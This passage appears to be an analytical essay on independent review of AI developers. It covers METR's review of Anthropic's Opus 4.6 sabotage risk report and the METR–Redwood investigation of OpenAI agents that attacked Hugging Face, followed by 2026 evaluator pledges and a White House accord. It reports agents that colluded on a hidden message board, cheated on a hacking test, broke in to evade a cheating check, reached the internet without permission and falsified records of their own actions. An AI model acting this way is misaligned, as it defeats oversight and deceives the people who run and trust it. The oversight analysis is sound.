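METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with a pilot in October 2025. Its review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 is especially useful because METR described in detail the terms it worked under. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting its successors' training data.

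Anthropic gave METR the full report on 11 February 2026, including five passages that it planned to remove from the public version. It also shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent back a draft of its own review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised its report. METR then updated its review and published both versions of it, so readers could see what it had thought of the original report.

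In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought the argument for it was weaker than Anthropic made it look. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from its tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. METR also doubted the evidence on what the model could do unaided.

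That evidence came mainly from a survey of staff. In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the fuller account in the model's system card. Three of the 16 had first answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after somebody followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, or they may have felt pressure to give the answer the company preferred. METR could not tell which without knowing more about the follow-up. Someone who read only the risk report would not have known that almost a third of the employees had at first disagreed.

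METR also disclosed facts that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic's automated check for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, although staff then reviewed the ones it missed. A test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention used a flawed method, and the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. That is reassuring about the model, but METR sensibly concluded that other tests might contain mistakes too.

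After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped eight of its criticisms, two of them significant. A reviewer questioned a company's account and the company changed it, which is much of what Bovens means by accountability. His definition also includes consequences, but METR could not punish anyone or delay anything, and Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks when METR finished.

METR counted those weeks as evidence, writing that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about harms that customers would notice, but weaker evidence about harms that only the company could detect, such as the break-ins during tests, which Anthropic itself later missed for weeks.

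METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review, which led METR to reword one minor point, and could also veto the whole review. Anthropic let METR announce at the start that the review was under way, so its absence would have looked suspicious if Anthropic had vetoed it. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

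METR found that publishing the five removed passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little about the risk, though it thought part of one could be published. It also corrected the stated reasons for removing two of them. Anthropic had withheld one as intellectual property, but METR found that it was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR would have labelled the other a matter of operational security as well as public safety. These corrections are small, but an outsider with only the public version could not have made them. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the other information it had shared privately.

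### The August 2026 reports on the Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days in its offices, but after the researchers pointed out that their data were incomplete, it invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they stayed six days in total. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and ended with about 1,300. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

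| | METR on Anthropic's report | METR and Redwood on OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to questions | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and nine OpenAI researchers |
| Who could redact | Anthropic | OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work |
| Who paid | METR's policy is to take no payment | No payment, but about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis |
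| Who controlled publication | Anthropic had a veto | The reviewers could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important |

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The reviewers found a different main motive. Within hours of meeting on an improvised message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to any of the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could stop it from detecting that they had cheated.

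The agents were wrong about this. As far as the reviewers understood, OpenAI had never built the check they feared, and the agents could have just handed in the answers. The explanation still matters for preventing another attack. A company that thinks its models were stealing answers will lock the answers away more carefully, which would do little to stop models that already have the answers and are trying to hide how they got them.

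The reviewers also gave the first clear idea of the scale. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, though people had assumed only one or two were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. The reviewers also found that some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such entries, all small experiments that were easy to spot.

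OpenAI decided what the reviewers would not study. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed to leave out its safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repairs. The facts most embarrassing to the company fall in those areas, and OpenAI disclosed them itself. According to its technical report, around 26 May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over the software that supplied their programs. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents began the activity that led to the attack.

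OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board. But no outsider has checked this account of who knew what, the part that matters most for judging the company's conduct. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm it. Forlini (2026) also notes, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents and did not answer her question about them.

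The reviewers acknowledged the limits of their work. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems. They had too much material to read, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and the reviewers could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. The finding about motive is probably sound, because it fits both the agents' messages and the reasoning in many transcripts, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

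The reviewers also admitted to a conflict of interest that is harder to fix. METR depends on good relations with the companies it studies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in. They wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't have this problem, because airlines can't refuse to let them in. Shortly after the attack became public, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder.

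### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more regular access. In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator inside a company could see test results when the staff do, follow the internal debate about them, and raise objections before a release, which METR had no chance to do with Opus 4.6.

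On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

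An appointment is a start, but the working terms will determine whether either promise improves on the METR reviews. If the company can confine an embedded evaluator to certain dates or veto the findings, the evaluator would know more than METR did but might not be able to tell the public any more. The accord covers more companies, including xAI and Meta, which have disclosed less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could examine a company more thoroughly, because an audit can easily become a check that the right documents exist.

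The Illinois audits will start more than a year after these promises and may be shallower than a good embedded evaluation, but a company that skips an audit can expect the attorney general to sue. If it dismissed its embedded evaluators, it would face only criticism. Anthropic accepted that kind of criticism in February, when it dropped its promise to pause.

The companies could make their promises enforceable without waiting for Illinois. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If Anthropic or OpenAI committed in its framework to having embedded evaluators who can see internal records and publish their findings, it would be legally required to keep that commitment. It could remove the commitment later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
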